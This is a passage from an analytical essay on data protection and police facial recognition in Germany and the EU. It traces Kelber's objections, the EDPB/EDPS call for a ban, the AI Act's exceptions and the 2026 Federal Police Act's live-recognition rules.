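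State authorities, not Kelber, had jurisdiction over these systems. Saxony's data protection office had not received the required impact assessment. It had no doubt that live facial comparison of passers-by was unconstitutional, citing the Federal Constitutional Court's decision on number plates.

### Where Kelber drew the line

Kelber also objected to some uses outside policing. heise's *Criticism from Kelber* reports that in his last days in office in 2024, he opposed a plan to let airlines, airport operators and ground handling companies read the photo on a passport's chip. With the passenger's consent, the companies would have compared it once with a picture taken at the airport and deleted the data no later than three hours after departure. The government estimated that this would save a minute per passenger, or about 631,500 hours a year.

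This was verification rather than identification. Kelber objected that private companies would gain access for the first time to biometric photos the state had produced for official documents. He considered the risk of misuse "disproportionate to the intended improvement of the individual travel experience".

He also doubted that the change would save a minute. Companies could already read the printed code in a passport, and the passenger has to hold the document to a reader in both cases. A glance at the printed photo was enough to check identity. He was not convinced that consent would be voluntary if passengers who refused had to wait longer or might miss their flight.

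The argument about necessity is stronger here than the one about misuse because the data is stored only briefly. If the check saves hardly any time, there is little reason to give companies access to the chip, however well they protect the data.

Kelber applied a similar test to public bodies. In his report for 2023, the BfDI's *32. Tätigkeitsbericht für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit*, he recommended giving them access to the chip photo only if an especially important public task made it strictly necessary and no less intrusive method was available. He also warned that a new law could lead to "shadow databases", because it let the police transfer data from the chip to other systems without clear limits on purpose and duration. In the same report he criticised Worldcoin, which scans people's irises to prove that they are human, and argued that a fingerprint, unlike a password,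 stays the same for life.

Kelber's more favourable remarks about passport checks in June 2024 accompanied a paper by the Berlin Group, an international data protection working group that his office chaired. The paper made recommendations for private and public uses and expressed the same reservations as Kelber about public spaces and emotion recognition. In its press release, the BfDI explained that facial recognition could be used over longer periods to link people to information about their movements, political views and health. The group included data protection authorities, government agencies and researchers, so the distinction between acceptable and dangerous uses had support beyond Kelber's office.

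### Online face search by the police after Kelber

Soon after Kelber left, the governing parties proposed a security package that would have allowed the BKA, the Federal Police and criminal investigators to compare faces with pictures from the internet. His successor, Specht-Riemenschneider (2024), sent the Bundestag her objections in *Stellungnahme der Bundesbeauftragten für den Datenschutz und die Informationsfreiheit* just over a week after taking up the post. She wrote that the government had not consulted her office. She accepted that the police need useful tools, but considered the conditions too vague and the effects on uninvolved people too serious.

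One of her examples was a crime filmed at a public festival. Investigators could have run the faces of many visitors through an internet search just to find witnesses, even if their statements were not important to the case. She also gave the example of an honest customer of a criminal pawnbroker. She wanted parliament to limit the searches to a shorter list of serious crimes and to require investigators to immediately delete data that could not serve as evidence.

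Her most far-reaching objection concerned the source of the pictures. The EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that build or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of images from the internet or surveillance cameras, so the police could not build their own version of Clearview. She wrote that there was general agreement that they should not become customers of Clearview or PimEyes either. They would therefore have to collect the internet's current pictures again for every search, which she called unrealistic with today's technology.

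Without a stored database, a police system that downloaded and analysed 10,000 pictures a second would need about five weeks to search 30 billion, the number Clearview reportedly holds, and would have to start again for the next suspect. More computers would shorten the search, so this obstacle may not last. But repeatedly scanning billions of faces to find one person would hardly be less intrusive than keeping a database.

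The police could also search only a few websites where they expect to find a suspect. This would be faster and easier to describe as targeted, but much less useful for identifying a stranger. A broader search, like the ones that attract investigators to Clearview, is harder to reconcile with the scraping ban.

In a fuller version of her opinion, Specht-Riemenschneider added that the draft might let the BKA keep the pictures it collected for each search. Over many searches, these could add up to a lasting copy of large parts of the internet. AlgorithmWatch's *Stellungnahme zu den Gesetzentwürfen* (2024), written for an alliance against facial recognition, demanded that parliament delete the biometric powers altogether.

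The idea returned in 2026, when the federal government introduced bills to let the police and the Federal Office for Migration and Refugees search the internet with facial recognition, and to allow the analysis of large linked datasets. By the first reading on 9 July, opponents had collected more than 167,000 signatures against the bills, according to Baack (2026) in *Mehr als 167.000 Unterschriften gegen das Überwachungspaket*. The states were also expanding police powers, and Jennissen (2026) warned in *KI für alle* that the internet was becoming a police database.

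The bills reached an expert hearing in the Bundestag's interior committee on 21 September 2026 and were not yet law. *Sachverständige halten Gesetzentwürfe für verfassungswidrig* (Köver, 2026) reports that experts considered them unconstitutional. However, the Bundestag's *Geteiltes Echo zur Stärkung digitaler Ermittlungsbefugnisse* (2026) describes views ranging from approval, sometimes with requests for changes, to complete rejection.

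Live facial recognition, which Kelber had opposed since 2019, moved ahead separately and faster. In July the Bundestag voted for a new Federal Police Act that included it, but had to vote again because of a mishap, according to taz's *Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* (2026). The bill got the necessary majority on 25 September, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei* (2026). The regional news site inFranken reported that this time the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, also agreed.

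## The European call for a ban and the exceptions in the AI Act

The Federal Police's new power is possible because of exceptions in the EU's AI Act that Europe's data protection authorities had tried to prevent. The European Commission proposed the regulation on 21 April 2021. Eight weeks later, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, called for a general ban on the automated recognition of people in publicly accessible spaces. Kelber supported this call. The final law allows the police to use live facial recognition in some cases and restricts retrospective searches even less.

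### What the data protection authorities asked for

The EDPB and EDPS's *Joint Opinion 5/2021* (2021) was advice that neither the European Parliament nor the member states had to follow. The two bodies wanted the ban to apply "in any context", so it would have bound shops and football clubs as well as the police. They wanted it to cover faces, voices, fingerprints, DNA, the way people walk or type, and other signals from the body or behaviour. They also wanted to prohibit large-scale identification of people online.

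The two bodies questioned the proportionality of such a system because it has to process the data of everyone who passes in order to identify a few people. They gave passengers at airports and stations as an example. People can be scanned without doing anything, so they may not know about it and can hardly exercise their rights in time. The two bodies also predicted that people would irreversibly lose the anonymity they can reasonably expect in public, which would discourage them from speaking, assembling and moving about freely.

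The two bodies were writing about identification at a distance. Taken literally, their proposed ban on recognising human features in any context would also cover a traveller who unlocks a phone with their face on a station platform, but they probably did not intend this.

The Commission's draft already prohibited live identification by the police, but with a list of exceptions. The EDPB and EDPS thought that the conditions for the draft's bans were so narrow that they might turn out to be meaningless in practice. They had three objections to the rules on identification:

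- The draft covered only identification without "a significant delay", and it was unclear what that meant. A retrospective search of footage from a political protest can deter people from demonstrating just as a live one can.
- A scan is not necessarily less intrusive because it serves a particular purpose. Private security firms that identify passers-by pose the same threat to privacy.
- There will almost always be enough suspects to justify running the system continuously, whatever conditions the law sets.

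The Hamburg police's G20 database, which also included bystanders, shows why the objection about delay is convincing. The objection about purpose is weaker because the reason for a scan affects whether the intrusion is justified, even if the scan is equally intrusive whether the police are looking for a kidnapped child or a shoplifter. The Federal Constitutional Court weighed the purpose of number plate scanning against its intrusiveness. The third objection is a prediction, and its plausibility depends on whom the police may search for.

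### How far Kelber supported the ban

The heads of the national authorities sit on the EDPB, and under German law the Federal Commissioner represents all of Germany's data protection authorities there. Kelber therefore had a part in the opinion, although one cannot tell from the collective text who argued for what.

In his activity report for 2023, published by the BfDI, Kelber wrote that he had already called in the joint opinion for a ban on using AI to automatically recognise personal characteristics in publicly accessible spaces. This demand went further than his 2019 recommendation, which had only advised Germany to do without facial recognition there. A ban in an EU regulation would also have addressed his concern that legal limits would be removed one after another, because the Bundestag could not have lifted it alone.

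Kelber did not oppose the AI Act as a whole. He noted that its risk levels matched a 2019 proposal by Germany's Data Ethics Commission, in which he had taken part, and he offered his office as the national AI supervisor. He welcomed the version the European Parliament adopted in June 2023 because it included bans that he and his European colleagues had asked for. That version banned all live identification in public spaces, but it fell short of the joint opinion because it still let the police search recorded footage for suspects in serious crimes if a judge approved.

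In the report, Kelber describes the negotiations as still under way, so he does not assess the exceptions that negotiators agreed in December 2023. His opening remarks at an April 2024 hearing on an earlier Federal Police bill did not mention facial recognition. In June 2024, when the final text was settled, he still saw high risks in public spaces and wanted clear limits. That position is compatible with rejecting every exception or accepting a few narrow ones. His support for a ban in 2021 does not show which view he held, because people often ask for more in a negotiation than they are prepared to accept.

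### What the AI Act prohibits and allows

Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited the police from using live remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes. The police may use it to search for missing people and for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to someone's life or physical safety, or a terrorist attack. The third purpose is to find people suspected of one of 16 types of offence, including murder, terrorism, drug trafficking and environmental crime, if the maximum sentence in the country concerned is at least four years. The Commission's draft had listed 32 types of offence and set the threshold at three years.

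A judge or an independent authority must approve the search in advance. In an urgent case the police can start without approval, but they must apply for it within 24 hours. If it is refused, the police must stop immediately and delete the data and the results. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, limit the search in time and place, and notify the data protection authority each time they use the system. No decision that harms someone legally may be based on a match alone.

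The rules are looser for retrospective searches, which the police can use for any criminal offence, not just those on the list. When they search for a particular suspect or convicted person, they need approval from a judicial or administrative authority, but can apply for it up to 48 hours after they start. They need no approval under the AI Act to make an initial identification of a possible suspect if they rely on objective facts directly linked to the offence. For example, if a shop camera has filmed a robber, investigators can compare the face with a police database to find a name. Untargeted searches with no link to an offence, a threat or a missing person remain illegal.

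The Act sets no time limit between live and retrospective use. Its definition of live identification includes "limited short delays", so the police cannot evade the ban by briefly delaying the video. It is unclear whether identification after an hour would count as retrospective, and the authorities' objection still applies on this point.

| Demand in the joint opinion | Final AI Act |
|---|---|
| No live identification by the police | Ban with three groups of exceptions |
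| No retrospective identification | Permission for targeted searches, often with approval |
| Same ban for private users | No such ban, but data protection law applies |
| Ban covers gait, voice and other signals as well as faces | Same range of signals, within the ban on live police use |
| No large-scale identification online | Ban only on untargeted scraping for face databases |
| No sorting of people by ethnicity, sex, or political or sexual orientation | Ban on inferring race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation, but not sex |
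| No emotion recognition, except for uses such as health and research | Ban only at work and in education, with medical and safety exceptions |

Member states may adopt stricter rules for both live and retrospective use. They don't need to pass a ban on live police use, because the exceptions apply only where national law expressly provides for them. This requirement superseded the Interior Ministry's earlier argument that section 27 of the Federal Police Act was sufficient. From February 2025, Germany had a complete ban on live police use until its parliament decided otherwise.

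### The dispute over the exceptions

Supporters of the exceptions point to cases in which hours matter. During the debate on the Federal Police Act, they cited the search for an abducted child, according to the Pforzheimer-Zeitung. A retrospective search can show that the child was at a station yesterday, whereas a live search might let officers reach the platform in time. A request for a similar power for the BKA, published in the criminal policy journal KriPoZ (2026), makes the same argument about terrorism, namely that to protect life and liberty, the police must be able to quickly identify and catch people who pose an immediate danger.

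The joint opinion has no good answer to the case of the abducted child. It compares the many people scanned with the few identified, but does not consider how much might depend on finding one of them. A child's life also clearly meets the standard that the Constitutional Court set for number plate scans.

Critics reply that rare cases are used to justify building a system that the police can then use for common ones. A search for one child requires cameras, software and trained officers at every station where the child might appear. Once these are in place, parliament can add another offence to the law without the police needing new equipment.

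This reply is strongest against the exception for suspects. Abductions and imminent attacks are rare, but at any time the police are looking for many people suspected of drug trafficking or robbery. If each of these suspects could justify a search, the authorities' prediction of continuous use would be realistic. The prediction is much less realistic for a law that covers only victims, missing people in danger and imminent threats. Such a law can still lead to the wider one, but parliament would have to pass that openly.

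### From a promised ban to a new police power

Germany's Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats had promised in their 2021 coalition agreement to rule out biometric recognition in public spaces through European law. The final AI Act did not do this, so the coalition could keep the substance of its promise only with a national ban.

The Bundestag held a hearing on such a ban in June 2024. According to one expert opinion, higher-ranking law permits a ban but does not require one. The AI Act supports the view that a ban is permitted, since it expressly lets member states adopt stricter rules. The Constitutional Court's number plate decision supports the view that a ban is not required, because the court allowed mass scanning in principle but insisted on limits.

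The coalition did not use this freedom. The Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Neue Befugnisse geplant* reports that the coalition's reform of the Federal Police Act failed when the government collapsed in 2024, after an earlier reform had failed in the Bundesrat in 2021. The next government, a coalition of Christian Democrats and Social Democrats, tried again, and this time the Bundestag's interior committee added live facial recognition to the bill in July 2026, two days before the vote.

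According to a 2026 Bundestag committee report, opponents still wanted Germany's law implementing the AI Act to rule out both live and retrospective identification in public spaces. They cited the deterrent effect, the risk of discrimination and the doubtful benefit for the security authorities. The Left party argued that false matches quickly turn people into suspects. A separate Bundestag motion called for banning both the state and private companies from using facial recognition to identify people in public, which would have come closer to the joint opinion.

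The July vote was procedurally flawed because the bill needed a majority of all members, at least 316, but the Bundestag passed it in a standing vote without an exact count. Biometric Update's *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police* cites the investigative newsroom Correctiv, which concluded from video footage that fewer than 316 members had been in the chamber. On 25 September the Bundestag repeated the final vote by roll call, without debate, according to Hausding's (2026) *Schlussabstimmung über die Modernisierung des Bundespolizeigesetzes* on the parliament's website. The result was 322 to 134, with 118 abstentions. The Greens, the Left party and three members of the far-right AfD voted against the bill, according to the parliamentary monitoring site abgeordnetenwatch.

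### What the Federal Police may do

The text of the new section 31b is in the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Innenausschusses* (2026). The Federal Police may put four groups of people on the search list:

- people responsible for an urgent danger to someone's life, or to the existence or security of the Federation or a state;
- people who, on the basis of specific facts, are likely to commit a terrorist offence in the foreseeable future;
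- specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- missing people whose life is in urgent danger or who are at risk of serious harm to their health.

The section is narrower than the AI Act in that it does not let the police search for someone only to prosecute a past crime, and it sets stricter conditions for searching for missing people. But it also allows searches when the security of the state is in danger, which is not one of the AI Act's exceptions. The police could lawfully use that ground only when there is also a threat to life or physical safety, or a threat of a terrorist attack.

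Each search requires a court order and may last no more than 72 hours. In an emergency, senior Federal Police officials can order it, but the order lapses unless the court confirms it within 24 hours. Two trained officers must check each match separately, or one if there is no time for two. The software may compare faces only with live images, not stored recordings, and the police must not link the search list to other databases. They must use a system from a provider in the EU or the Schengen area.

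These rules largely meet the conditions Bauer and colleagues had proposed, except that the Federal Commissioner has a smaller role. The police do not have to consult the commissioner before a search, but they report each application and the court's decision to the commissioner within three months of the ruling.

The short search list should also reduce false alarms. At Südkreuz the test cameras captured about 26,000 people a day, so a 72-hour search there would involve about 78,000 scans. The ministry's false alarm rate of 0.1 percent came from a list of roughly 300 people. If every comparison carries the same risk, a list of one person would produce one false alarm in about 300,000 scans, and roughly three out of four such searches would produce none. Kelber's objection that the error rate was "far too high" is therefore weak when applied to such a search. The EDPB and EDPS's objection about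 proportionality still applies, because the police would scan tens of thousands of people to find one.

Whether the searches remain exceptional depends partly on how often the court extends an order. It can do so by up to 72 hours at a time, for as long as the conditions are met. The search for an abducted child may take a few days, but someone the police expect to commit a terrorist offence can remain under suspicion for months.

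Past practice suggests that the Federal Police would make modest use of face searches. The Bundestag paper estimates that they carry out about 80 preventive measures a year, a figure it uses to calculate the additional cost to the courts. Even if all 80 were 72-hour face searches at the same station, they would cover only 240 days of the year. However, the estimate is based on earlier years, when the police did not have this power.

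There was already pressure to extend live recognition before the Bundestag had voted on it for the Federal Police. KriPoZ published a request, dated June 2026, for an express power that would let the BKA use live identification against international terrorism. Kelber had warned about this kind of expansion, although the request is not yet law and stays within the AI Act's exceptions.

The committee also added section 31a, which lets software look for weapons, suspicious movements and people in need of help. If officers confirm a danger, the system can follow the person from camera to camera. The detection must not use biometric data that would identify anyone, so the AI Act's ban on live identification does not apply. The broader ban that the joint opinion called for extended to behavioural signals and might have covered this system.

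The Federal Police must record how many false matches their live searches produce, which would provide the operational figures that the Südkreuz trial could not. They must also work with a scientific institution to evaluate the effectiveness of both sections and their impact on fundamental rights. The evaluation period does not begin until two years after the first system goes into operation.
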